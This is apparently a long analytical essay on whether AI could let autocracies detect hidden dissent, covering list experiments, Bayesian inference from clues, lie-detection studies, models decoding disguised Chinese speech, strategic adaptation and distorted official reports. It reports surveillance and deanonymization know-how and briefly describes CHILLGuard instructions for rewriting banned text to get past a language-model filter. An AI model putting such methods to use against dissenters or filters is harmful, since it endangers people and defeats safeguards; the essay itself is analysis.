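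Both problems are worse in minority regions. Dimitrov found that neither Bulgaria nor China could recruit enough informants among ethnic minorities, who also sent in few complaints. He also found that both governments turned to repression and forced assimilation. A model that could read minority languages would relieve the shortage of people who can read them, but it would do less about people's unwillingness to tell the state anything.

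Pei doubts that other autocracies can copy the system by buying Chinese equipment, because they would lack the Chinese Communist Party's hold over society. AI analysts would weaken this argument a little, because a poor dictatorship that could never have hired 100,000 analysts could rent AI to do the same work. But it would still lack the informants and the officials who knock on doors.

### Plans and opinions

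A shortage of analysts did limit some tasks. The Stasi could not compare all its files with one another, read everything its informers had originally reported, or search a year of telephone calls for a name that had only just become interesting. Automated reading would change these tasks completely. It would also help the police find people who are planning something together, because they have to communicate. Someone organising a strike, for example, must tell the other workers accurately when to walk out. If the state can obtain that message, the main difficulty is picking it out from all the others, though the organisers may stop using their phones.

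People can keep their opinions to themselves, so an AI that reads all of a worker's messages may find only praise for a government he detests. The main limit on measuring support for the government was therefore how truthful people were, except where the state could learn something from complaints or from informers whom people trusted. The same limit applies to predicting how many people would join a protest once it looked safe, which is harder still because many of them don't know whether they would join.

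AI analysts would probably make the most difference in countries that already record a great deal and have few people to read it. They would have made much less difference in East Germany in the autumn of 1989, when the Stasi already knew who the organisers were and the leadership had no solution to the problems it was reading about.

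## Can a more capable AI find out what people hide?

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that a powerful AI might produce a list of everyone who disagrees with a government, even if the disagreement "isn't explicit in anything they say or do". He imagines the AI breaking into any computer system, reading all electronic messages and perhaps listening to conversations through microphones it has taken over. It could then gauge the public mood and find pockets of disloyalty before they grew.

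Finding out what people hide could mean any of three tasks. A ruler may want to know how many people oppose him, whether a particular teacher in Henan opposes him, or what people will do, such as whether 10,000 of them will march on Friday. An AI could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, just as a pollster can predict an election without knowing how any of her neighbours will vote.

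No AI, however capable, could detect someone's opposition if it left no trace in anything the AI could observe. Greater capability could therefore help only where there are faint traces, and whether it would depends on how much information they contain.

### Why more praise tells the ruler nothing new

Suppose a share t of the population opposes the government, and each opponent hides it with probability f. If no supporter pretends to be an opponent, the share of people who openly oppose the government is

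t(1 − f).

Suppose 5 per cent of the population openly opposes the government. That could mean 10 per cent is opposed and half of them hide it, or 50 per cent is opposed and nine in ten of them hide it. The ruler would hear the same things in the same proportions either way. But someone who publicly praises the government has about a 5 per cent chance of being a secret opponent in the first case and about a 47 per cent chance in the second.

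Collecting more statements of the same kind does not help. A random sample of 1,000 people would put open opposition between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, and a sample of a million would narrow this to between 4.96 and 5.04. The ruler would then know open opposition, t(1 − f), very precisely, but he needs true opposition, t. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different states of the world produce the same data. A better model would not solve it, because a dissident who copies out an official slogan writes the same sentence as a true believer, and even a perfect reader could not tell them apart by that sentence.

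More of the same data can reveal changes in opposition if people's fear stays constant. If open opposition rises from 5 to 6 per cent and the share of opponents who speak openly has not changed, true opposition has grown by a fifth, whether from 10 to 12 per cent or from 50 to 60. But if people are speaking up because they have become less afraid, opposition may not have grown at all.

Information theory has a general rule of this kind, the data-processing inequality. Let X be a person's real opinion, Y everything the AI can observe and Z the AI's conclusion. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much learning Y reduces our uncertainty about X. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the opinion can influence the conclusion only through the data, then

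I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing data cannot add to the information they contain about a person's opinion. If half the population is opposed and nine in ten opponents hide it, a person's public statement contains only about 0.05 bits of information about her opinion, and even the best analyst imaginable could get no more than that from it.

The inequality sets a ceiling but doesn't show how close today's software comes to it. Y also has to include whatever the model learned in training, since an analyst who has read a hundred dissidents' memoirs will get more from a diary than one who has read none. Amodei's side therefore has a good reply, which is that people control their praise carefully but also produce many other signals that they control less well. These signals can distinguish cases that public statements cannot, and a better model can extract more from each signal.

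### Measuring the average

Survey researchers can already estimate hidden opposition without AI by running a list experiment. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for Xi Jinping. Each person reports only how many statements she agrees with. If the groups average 1.6 and 2.3, about 70 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed her own view of it.

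In an online survey of about 2,000 Chinese people in June 2020, 94 per cent said they supported Xi when asked directly, but a list experiment in the same survey put his support at 65 to 70 per cent. Agreement that China's system of government is best was 86 per cent in direct answers and just over 50 per cent by the list method. The list method also put the share of people kept from protesting by fear of repression at nearly 40 per cent, far more than admitted this when asked directly.

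About 6 per cent openly withheld support from Xi, while the list experiment suggested that 30 to 35 per cent did so in private, which makes f in the formula about 0.8. Real support may be even lower, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust the method. But two other list experiments in China found much less falsification. One found between 5 and 14 percentage points, and the other found none, perhaps because some of its statements were easy to check, such as whether the respondent attended a sports match every week.

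A ruler could commission such a survey himself, but he could not use it to identify individuals. It would also work only if respondents believed that nobody could infer their individual answers, and people who think an AI is reading everything on their phones have less reason to believe this.

Refusals to answer might be a simpler measure. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) compared how often people in many countries skipped questions about their government with how often they skipped harmless ones. China had one of the largest gaps, but in most autocracies the gap was similar to that in democracies. Shen and Truex took this as a reason to doubt that people in autocracies widely feign support, though they noted that the harshest governments do not allow such surveys.

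Shamaileh, in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, shows why silence is a poor guide. In Shamaileh's model, a person's answer is a compromise between what she thinks and what the government wants to hear:

answer = (d × g + c × p) / (d + c).

Here p is her true opinion on a scale from 1 to 5, g is the answer the government prefers, d is how much repression she faces and c is how much she dislikes lying. Suppose she has no confidence in the government (p = 1) and does not much mind lying (c = 0.1), and the government prefers a 5 (g = 5). Under mild repression (d = 0.1) her answer is 3, which means "don't know". Under severe repression (d = 0.8) it is about 4.6, so she chooses 5, the nearest option, and says she has a great deal of confidence.

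Refusals therefore rise as people become afraid, then fall when they become very afraid and switch from self-censorship to preference falsification. Shamaileh simulated 2,000 states whose citizens had identical opinions but faced different levels of repression. Their answers differed, and the refusal rate did not reliably indicate how many people were lying. An AI that treated a low rate of "don't know" answers as a sign of honesty would make its largest errors in the countries where people were most afraid.

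Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, looked for people whose survey answers were inconsistent. Their data came from a 2006 Chinese survey that was under way in Shanghai when the city's party chief was dismissed over corruption charges, a move many people saw as a purge. They used latent profile analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. The 119 people interviewed before the dismissal fell into two groups, supporters and critics. The 281 interviewed afterwards included a third group, which made up about 29 per cent of them. When asked whether following the government is always correct, members of this group tended to agree or give no answer, but they took critical positions on less direct questions, such as whether courts should obey the government.

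Baik and Shen regard these people as likely falsifiers, but inconsistent answers can also come from inattention or mixed views. About 65 per cent of those interviewed after the dismissal gave consistently loyal answers. The method cannot distinguish the real supporters among them from people who hide their opinions on every question, so the identification problem recurs among the people a secret police would most want to sort.

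Baik and Shen also tested the method on 1,000 simulated respondents, and it classified 96 per cent of them correctly. The simulation favoured the method, because the falsifiers in it lied on two questions and were mostly truthful on the other four. Even so, the method assigned 37 of the 45 respondents it misclassified to the wrong group with a probability above 99 per cent. Baik and Shen advise against using the method to judge individuals. A police force that ignored this advice would be nearly certain about some of the people it misclassified.

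### From the average to one person

To name secret opponents, an AI needs signals that vary from person to person, and ordinary writing contains many. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) asked language models to infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users, including age, income and place of birth, from their comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. For instance, it inferred that someone complaining about waiting for a "hook turn" lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The work cost about a hundredth of what human readers would have cost.

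The eight attributes did not include political opinions, and the correct answers came from people who had read the same profiles. The experiment therefore showed that a model could quickly and cheaply find what a careful reader could also find. It did not test whether a model can infer what careful readers miss, which it would have to do to identify secret dissenters.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether users of Reddit and the debating site Debate.org were Republicans or Democrats, using only what those users had written on subjects other than politics. The model scored 0.80 for Reddit and 0.69 for Debate.org, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. From a single Reddit text, it scored only about 0.61. It did better when they combined many texts by the same person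 and relied on those the model was most confident about. Texts about religion revealed more than texts about sport, and useful words included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better. The more serious limitation is that these people were not hiding their politics. The Debate.org users had stated their party on their profiles, and the Reddit users had written popular comments in a partisan forum, although Lee and colleagues left that forum's comments out of the test. Someone who fears the police may also avoid topics that only hint at her politics. And "Taylor Swift" is informative because Americans have argued in public about what liking her means. In a country without open politics, tastes may be less closely related to opinions, and a model would have less text to learn the connection from.

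But people's opinions in China are correlated across issues. Pan and Xu (2025), in *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism*, surveyed mostly urban Chinese adults and students from 2018 to 2020, avoiding the most sensitive questions. People who favoured liberal political institutions also tended to favour free markets (a correlation of about 0.5) and to be less nationalist. Their views were about as stable over time as those of Americans. So an AI could learn something about a person's attitude to democracy from their remarks on price controls, which they have less reason to disguise. It would not learn much, because a correlation of 0.5 means that one opinion accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

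Bayes' rule shows how much such a clue is worth. Suppose 10 per cent of people oppose the government, so the odds that any one of them does are 1 to 9. A woman's messages contain a phrase that 30 per cent of opponents use and only 10 per cent of supporters. The rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two rates:

(1/9) × (0.30/0.10) = 1/3.

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25 per cent, up from 10, so she is still probably a supporter. If half the population were opposed, the same phrase would raise the probability that she is opposed from 50 to 75 per cent. The AI therefore needs a good estimate of how many people are opposed before it can judge an individual. Combining dozens of clues could make it much more certain, which is the best argument for Amodei's list. But clues often overlap. Someone who listens to one exiled singer probably listens to another, and counting the two habits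 as independent evidence would make the AI far too confident.

Some of the clues could come from what people do rather than what they write. Lee and colleagues recount how researchers have inferred personal traits from Facebook likes, browsing histories and music records. Such traces are harder to fake than praise because people have other reasons for what they do. Posting a slogan once a week is easy, but few people would give up their favourite music to look loyal. Those other reasons also make the traces ambiguous, since most people who play a banned singer's songs presumably just like the songs.

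### Detecting the lie itself

An AI would not need any of these clues if it could tell from someone's praise whether she meant it. People are bad at this. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), they correctly tell lies from truth about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Software does better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research on detecting lies in text. Average accuracy was 74.4 per cent, and large language models did no better than much simpler statistical models. If a detector with that accuracy is equally accurate on lies and truths, its flagging a statement multiplies the odds that the statement is a lie by about 2.9, roughly the same factor as for the single phrase in the example above.

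Loconte and colleagues think this ceiling of 70 to 75 per cent has a lot to do with research methods. Only about one report in eight used statements that someone could verify. If a tenth of the labels in a test are wrong, even a perfect detector will score only 90 per cent. Bad labels can also make detectors look better than they are, for instance when the fake reviews in a collection come from a different source than the real ones and the software learns to recognise the source. So the ceiling does not prove that lies are undetectable. A more capable model might exceed it, though language models have not done so yet.

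The average also covers many kinds of lies that have little to do with politics. Fake reviews were the most common subject. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested models on lies embedded in otherwise true accounts, and the best model was right 64 per cent of the time.

Preference falsification is a lie about what the speaker believes, so it may contain no false fact to catch. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) studied this kind of lie by having participants write arguments for a given statement and report separately whether they believed it. Models that had done well on older collections of lies performed close to chance on these arguments. Language models, including larger ones, mostly called the arguments honest. In their explanations, they often cited correct facts or personal opinions as signs of sincerity.

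This is the most relevant of the lie-detection studies, but its conditions differ from a security service's. The participants had little to lose, and the models were given one text by a stranger. A service with ten years of someone's messages could notice that her style stiffens whenever she mentions the president. But she might write that way because she is afraid of making a mistake, and supporters can be afraid too.

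### Where would the truthful answers come from?

The 30 and 10 per cent in the example were invented. A real system would have to learn how often opponents and supporters use a phrase, which requires verified data on some people's true opinions, called ground truth. The ruler wants the system because people hide their opinions, but that also makes ground truth scarce.

Exiles are a promising source of training data. A government may still have what an emigrant posted before she left, when she was careful, and can compare it with what she writes now that she is safe. A few thousand such pairs would give a model examples of how people write while hiding dissent. But people who leave may be richer, better educated or angrier than opponents who stay, and may also hide their views differently. Protests during a crisis offer similar pairs, since the police can look up the earlier messages of everyone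 who marched. But the marchers would be the bravest opponents, and some might be exaggerating their opposition.

Private messages are closer to the truth, whether leaked or intercepted by the state. Most people who hide their opinions from the government still share them with someone. A husband usually knows what his wife thinks of the president because she has told him. An AI that can listen to them at home doesn't need to infer her opinion from her taste in music. Amodei's list therefore depends at least as much on access to the places where people still talk freely as on the AI's intelligence.

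People answer anonymous surveys honestly, but language models make it easier to work out who they are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that matches pseudonymous accounts by what their owners write. In one test it found 68 per cent of the possible matches, and nine out of ten of the matches it made were right. The best older method found almost none. A government could use such a tool to attach names to people's written answers and train a model on the result. It could probably do this on a large scale only once, because respondents who heard about it would stop answering honestly.

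People also tell chatbots things they would not post online. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, a chatbot that appeared friendly got simulated users to reveal private details by steering the conversation towards them. A government that could read chatbot logs would learn what people are curious about as well as what they claim to believe. But someone who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 may be a dissident or a student who has just heard of it.

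All these sources cover people who revealed their views to somebody at some point. The hardest people to find are those who never do, and a model can judge them only by assuming that they resemble the others. The government would struggle to check this assumption. Interrogation would not settle it, because frightened people will confess to opinions they do not hold, and a model trained on such confessions would learn to predict whom the police tend to arrest rather than what people believe.

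A more capable AI might need fewer examples, since a model trained on a great deal of text could detect possible irony without data on thousands of verified dissidents. But it is hard to turn such signs into a reliable probability that someone is disloyal. Without an independent way to tell who is disloyal, the police would not know whether, of the people the AI rated 90 per cent likely to be disloyal, nine in ten were disloyal or only three in ten.

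### Knowing every opinion is not enough

Even a ruler with an accurate file on everyone's opinion might not be able to predict an uprising, as the Iranian case suggested. Kuran's threshold model of revolution shows why. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before he will join. It depends on how much he dislikes the government, but also on how afraid he is and how much he minds pretending to support it.

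Imagine ten workers who all detest the government equally. One will protest alone, one will join when he sees one other person protesting, one needs to see two, and so on up to nine. Their thresholds are

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The worker with threshold 0 goes out into the street, which brings out the worker with threshold 1. Now there are two of them, so the next one joins, and soon all ten are protesting. Then change one detail. The worker with threshold 1 has just had a child and wants to see two people in the street before he risks it. The thresholds are now

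0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

One man protests alone and nobody joins him. In both cases, the ruler's file would list all ten workers as opponents of the ruler, but one case would end in a general uprising and the other in a single arrest.

The same thing can happen in a whole country. People's willingness to protest depends on how many others they see protesting, and the crowd keeps growing as long as the share of people willing to protest is greater than the share already protesting. When 3 per cent of the population is in the streets, the protest grows if 3.1 per cent is willing to be there and stalls if only 2.9 per cent is. To predict which will happen, the ruler would have to measure people's willingness on the right day and to within a fraction of a percentage point.

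An AI might try to estimate thresholds as well as opinions. It could learn that new parents are cautious and that people whose friends have been arrested are either more frightened or angrier. But a rumour that soldiers are refusing to shoot can change thousands of thresholds in an hour. Better data about each person's character would improve the estimates, but thresholds depend partly on events that have not happened yet.

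The ruler may not need a forecast, though, because a rough estimate of thresholds could be enough to stop a protest from spreading. In the first group of workers, arresting the man with threshold 0 means that nobody starts, and arresting the man with threshold 4 stops the protest at four people. The police could probably find the man with threshold 0 without any of the techniques described here, because someone willing to protest alone is unlikely to have hidden his opinions well. They would need those techniques to find the man with threshold 4, who looks like any other quiet citizen. His arrest would also have to frighten his colleagues more than it angered them, since anger could lower their thresholds.

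An accurate list could also be awkward for the ruler. If half the country were on it, he could not arrest them all. He would have to keep the total secret from the public and from colleagues who, like Zhivkov's in Bulgaria, might take courage from it.

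## Can people keep changing their behaviour faster than the system learns?

Police can use a behaviour as a clue to people's opinions only as long as people keep doing it. Once people learn or guess what the police look for, they may stop, or start doing something else for show. Roberts told Truex that this is a cat-and-mouse game, in which each round of evasion gives the government a reason for more surveillance. If the government had transformative AI, the outcome would depend partly on how fast each side adapts, but also on what people have to give up to hide.

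### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Frankel and Kartik, 2019, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*). For example, if conspirators switch off their phones before they meet, a switched-off phone is a good clue. But once the police start arresting people for it, the conspirators leave their phones switched on at home.

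Goodhart's law doesn't predict which clues will become unreliable. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides a condition, that people alter their data only if the better result is worth more to them than the expense or effort of the change. A school might favour children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Books are cheap, so parents who hear of this will buy more. A spammer can likewise reword his message easily, but he can't remove the link, because without it the message is pointless. A call to protest has a similar weakness, since it must somehow convey a time and a place.

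The police could keep their rules secret, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider this reliable, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from who gets caught. Secrecy can also mislead the police. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that someone who hides a rule doesn't know what people think it is, and so can't be sure how they will respond.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when an owner keeps retraining a model on data that its own predictions have changed. Sometimes the model never settles. Suppose the police use the model to forecast each day whether a crowd will gather in a square. When they expect one, they fill the square with officers and nobody comes. The retrained model then forecasts a quiet day, the officers stay away, and the crowd gathers. The forecasts alternate forever and are always wrong,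 though the police may not mind being wrong when the square stays empty.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the owner's measure of error is smooth and has a single clear minimum, retraining settles whenever

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes slightly, while γ and β describe how the owner measures the model's errors. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. If it is 1 or more, the model may never settle. If a model does settle, retraining it every hour instead of every month would make it settle sooner, but would not lower ε, which depends on how people react. In the example of the square, hourly retraining would produce a wrong forecast every hour.

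Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the owner better odds. In his model, the average outcome is

αs + βh,

where s is a stable signal that the model does not influence, h is the model's current prediction, and β (a different quantity from the one above) is how strongly people respond to it. When people do the opposite of what the model predicts, β is negative. If the owner penalises large predictions with strength δ, retraining settles on αs/(1 + δ − β) as long as β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With α = 1, β = −3 and δ = 3, the predictions come out at a seventh of the true signal. They are much too small, but they still rank people in the right order, which may be enough to decide whom to watch first.

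This works only if some stable signal exists and everyone responds about equally strongly. If people can hide every sign of opposition, s is zero and the predictions shrink to zero. If some people are better at hiding than others, the ranking can be wrong too.

### Higher stakes, worse information

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ in how well they can game a system. Each person has a natural action, which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a gaming ability, which is how easily she can do more of it to look better. As the stakes rise, her behaviour reveals more about her gaming ability and less about her natural action.

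Take praise for the president. In a simple version of the model, the amount of praise someone posts is

x = n + kg,

where n is what she would post anyway, g is her gaming ability and k rises with the stakes. If n and g are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the share of the variation in praise that reflects real enthusiasm is 1/(1 + k²). When little depends on the posts, say k = 0.5, that share is 80 per cent. When jobs and travel permits depend on them and k = 2, it is 20 per cent, and the rest shows who is good at flattery. An AI that understood every post perfectly would face the same figures.

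Exaggeration makes the data less accurate when people exaggerate by different amounts that the government can't observe. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the government could simply subtract it. Frankel and Kartik therefore advise anyone who uses such data to commit in advance to relying on them less than would seem best once the data have been collected. People then have less reason to manipulate the data, which become more accurate. A government could in principle do this by attaching smaller rewards and penalties to what people post. But citizens would have to believe that it would keep to this commitment, and a security service that has just found a suspicious message has a strong reason to break it.

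Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's behaviour to additional observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. This could spoil some of an autocrat's best data, such as the complaint letters about housing and wages that Dimitrov studied. If an AI started scanning those letters for disloyalty, people would write more carefully, and the housing office would learn less about housing problems.

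### Sound-alikes, blank paper and sun masks

Chinese internet users have had years of practice at evading censorship. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026), on a protest movement in Taiwan, describes how activists in China do this with metaphors, animal symbols and homophones. Homophones work well in Chinese because several characters can share one sound, so a writer can replace a banned character with a harmless one and readers can still recognise the intended word.

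A new symbol can defeat software that reads text and still leave its users easy to identify. In November 2022, protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, which gave such software no words to read but did not hide the people holding them. The government announced a sweeping relaxation of its Covid rules on 7 December, but according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the authorities also detained or put pressure on some of the protesters.

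Protesters in Hong Kong hid from surveillance by carrying umbrellas and pointing lasers at cameras, and many people move political talk from public posts to private chats. Pan told Truex that about 90 per cent of the women she saw on a visit to China wore sun masks that left only their eyes and mouths visible. She thought most wore them out of vanity. Masks that many people wear for non-political reasons are better cover than masks designed by activists, because a mask that only protesters wear identifies them as protesters.

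### Can language models read disguised Chinese?

Researchers have tested this on insults, restaurant reviews and gambling advertisements, but not on dissent. In 2024, *ToxiCloakCN* found that replacing words with homophones or emoji made models significantly worse at detecting offensive Chinese text.

*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 real posts from RedNote, a Chinese social media site. Half of the posts were offensive. One reads "this building is sheltered from the wind", which in Chinese sounds like "this idiot has gone crazy". The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, found only 54 per cent of the offensive posts, although 88 per cent of the posts it flagged were offensive. GPT-4o found 44 per cent. Asking it to reason step by step made it worse, but giving it the pronunciation of each post in Latin letters raised the figure to 50 per cent. The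 model evidently had enough information about the sounds to do better, but did not make full use of it unprompted. That looks like a weakness of the model, and the models tested are now old.

Somewhat newer models did better on different material. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese reviews on Google Maps whose writers had hidden complaints from the businesses they were reviewing. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash found 92 per cent of the coded reviews, and 67 per cent of its flags were correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79 per cent, and 77 per cent of its flags were correct. In ordinary use more of the flags would be wrong, because coded reviews are much rarer than in the study's final collection, where about one in nine was coded. Wan and colleagues found only 19 among the first 5,391 reviews they read.

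The highest figure comes from *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Baidu and the People's Public Security University of China. The study tested ten models on 3,600 messages that hid a web address with homophones, split characters and stray symbols. The best model recovered the address 95.2 per cent of the time and the worst 35.2 per cent. When the models then visited the websites to judge whether the sites broke the rules, the best was right only 62.8 per cent of the time, partly because many visits failed for technical reasons.

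A program generated these disguises using fixed rules, which probably made them easier to undo than disguises people invent. Guo and colleagues criticise artificial examples for this reason. So the three tests suggest that mechanical disguises are becoming poor protection, but they do not show a steady rise from 54 to 95 per cent.

Models may not need to have seen a particular code to detect it either, because the ways people make codes change more slowly than the codes themselves. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, gave language models a list of the general ways people disguise meaning, and the models got better at detecting coded posts on TikTok and Bluesky and coded Chinese reviews.

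A censor can also make its own training examples. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese project to build a safety filter for language models, includes instructions for rewriting text that violates "core socialist values" so that it gets past a filter. The instructions recommend using homophones, historical allusions and excessive praise, and burying the point in a long academic discussion. Law writes that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read", but an AI could write thousands of disguised criticisms and train on them. It would still miss a disguise unlike any of them, as the blank sheets might have been.

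### A code that strangers can understand

With transformative AI, a government might not have to wait for retraining, since a capable model could infer a new code from the surrounding conversation. Suppose 100 people start using a code to organise a gathering, and the number doubles every three hours. It reaches about 100,000 in 30 hours. Censors who need a week to update their software would be too late to stop the gathering, but censors who need six hours could block the code when only 400 people know it.

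Four friends can call the president by the name of a teacher they all disliked, and an outsider may never work out whom they mean. But a code used to call thousands of strangers to a protest has to make sense to people who have only public posts and the news to go on, and a model that reads as well as they do has the same material. Public codes would then protect people only for the few hours before the model detected them.

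Ambiguous codes would last longer. If protesters say they are "going out for noodles", the AI may know the second meaning and still be unable to tell protesters from diners. Strangers have the same difficulty, but a curious one can walk past the noodle shop to check and lose nothing. The police would have to investigate many people who were only going out to eat. They could also delete every mention of noodles for a weekend, if the government were willing to accept the annoyance this would cause.

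Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to have the advantage when a surveillance system is new and citizens to catch up as they learn how it works. This is plausible for systems that update slowly. If the model learns from context, the order might reverse each time citizens adopt a new symbol, with citizens ahead at first and the government ahead soon afterwards. Even a short lead could be enough for an organiser who needs only one evening.

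### When citizens have AI too

Citizens could use AI to invent a new private code for every conversation or to disguise their writing style. Roberts suggested to Truex that AI might also do some of the work of banned organisations, such as searching government documents for evidence of corruption, without anyone having to meet.

This depends on whose AI people use. China blocks ChatGPT, and someone who asks a domestic chatbot for a code reveals that code to a company that answers to the government. But people can also run a downloadable Chinese model themselves and, as Pan pointed out, remove some of its political restrictions. A model on a laptop will usually be weaker than the government's, though, and it has access only to its owner's messages, while the government's may have access to everyone's. A weaker model might be enough for a small group that has agreed on a secret in advance.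 It would help much less in reaching strangers, who would need the secret too.

Machine-written text could help citizens by giving the police more to search. If an opposition group's software posted 999 fake calls to protest for every real one, police looking for the organisers would have many false leads, though a censor could still delete all 1,000 calls. But where platforms require real names, the group would need a thousand accounts that the police could not trace back to it.

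Noise also hurts the people it is supposed to protect, because someone who sees 1,000 calls to gather in different squares doesn't know where to go. Governments can produce noise too. Roberts has described how the Chinese government floods social media with distracting material during crises, and with AI it could add fake protest calls to find out who turns up. The police can check a suspicious call by sending an officer, but a citizen who guesses wrong may be arrested.

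### What hiding costs

A woman can escape much surveillance by leaving her phone at home, covering her face and discussing politics only with her sister, but this also makes her almost useless to an opposition movement. In Kuran's model, most people join a protest only after seeing others join, and opponents who hide well from the police are usually hidden from one another too.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that obedience won through fear eventually harms a ruler, because feigned loyalty misleads him. They do not measure this harm, and it may be small if Gehlbach and colleagues are right that a harsh ruler can be badly informed and still secure. People could keep adapting, and so keep his data poor indefinitely, without endangering him, as long as the ways they adapt also isolate them from one another.

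Some people stop hiding from surveillance and break the rules openly. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its rules on covering their hair, but many women still went out with their hair uncovered. The cameras also did not prevent millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government stayed in power by shooting protesters, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

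## Would AI free the ruler from officials who distort reports?

A ruler can misjudge his country even when his subjects hide nothing, because his own officials may misreport what they know. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (the ruler) has trouble getting agents (his officials) with aims of their own to report truthfully and carry out orders. Machines might reduce the ruler's dependence on these officials, as Roberts suggested to Truex.

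### From the township to the capital

News from a Chinese township passes through the county, the prefecture and the province before it reaches Beijing. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) explains why officials at each level would want to distort it. A scandal in a township could end the county leader's career, so he wants to know about it and to keep it from the prefecture, which controls his promotion. The prefecture's leader is in the same position with the province.

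Small distortions compound at each level of government. If the township, county, prefecture and province each raise a harvest figure by 5 per cent, Beijing receives a figure of about 122 tonnes for a harvest of 100. If each level passes on four in five of the complaints it receives, only about 41 per cent reach Beijing.

Mao's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, showed how much harm distorted reports can do. Local officials overstated grain harvests to please their superiors. The government took its usual share of the reported harvest, which left farmers with too little to eat. Together with Mao's other policies, this caused a famine that killed about thirty million people.

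Pan and Chen studied how officials distort reports by leaving things out, using leaked emails from one prefecture's propaganda department. Between 2012 and 2014, the department wrote 643 reports covering 3,423 online complaints. It sent some reports to the province and kept others for internal use. Complaints about schools or pollution were more likely to reach the province than complaints accusing the prefecture government of embezzlement, graft or violence. The department was also more likely to hide wrongdoing in counties whose leaders had worked with the prefecture's leaders, or came from the same place as them, than in other counties.

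The complaints that reached the province reflected real grievances, so the province would have struggled to prove that anyone had deceived it. Evidence from one prefecture cannot show how common such deception is, but the incentives Pan and Chen describe exist wherever superiors control officials' careers.

### Growth on paper

After Mao, China's leaders judged local officials by a few numbers, above all economic growth. New Books Network's *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* summarises a 2022 book in which the political scientist Jeremy Wallace argues that problems those numbers did not measure, including debt, corruption and pollution, grew while officials met their targets. According to Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable*, very few provinces reported growth below target, and many reported growth just above it. Some officials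 may have worked harder to reach the target, but others probably adjusted the figures.

Wallace looked for falsification in 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009 by comparing reported GDP growth with growth in electricity use, which officials have less reason to falsify because it gets less attention. In years when a province changed its governor or party secretary, reported GDP growth was about one percentage point higher than expected from electricity use. Officials most want to impress their superiors in those years. A real boom in services, which use little electricity, could produce the same pattern, but the result held when Wallace accounted for this.

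*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) estimates how much officials exaggerated growth in two places whose party secretaries were later found to have taken part in falsifying statistics. The estimated exaggeration rose by about 2.5 percentage points in Liaoning province after 2010 and by about 1.2 points in the city of Zhenjiang from 2012.

National governments exaggerate too. Martínez (2022) compared official growth in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 with growth in night-time light recorded by satellites, in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* Places get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake that. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In the Becker Friedman Institute's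 example, true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

The relationship between light and growth might differ between countries for reasons other than exaggeration, such as how much of the economy is farming. Martínez allowed for many such differences, and the gap remained. In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), he adds that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot verify, and that he found none in trade figures, which they can check.

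China's leaders have long known that official figures are unreliable. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who then ran Liaoning and later became premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made". He preferred to look at electricity use, rail cargo and bank loans. Railways charge by weight, so their cargo figures were fairly accurate. Officials had less reason to change these three numbers, so Li could use them to check officials' reports without AI.

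### An echo of the ruler's own views

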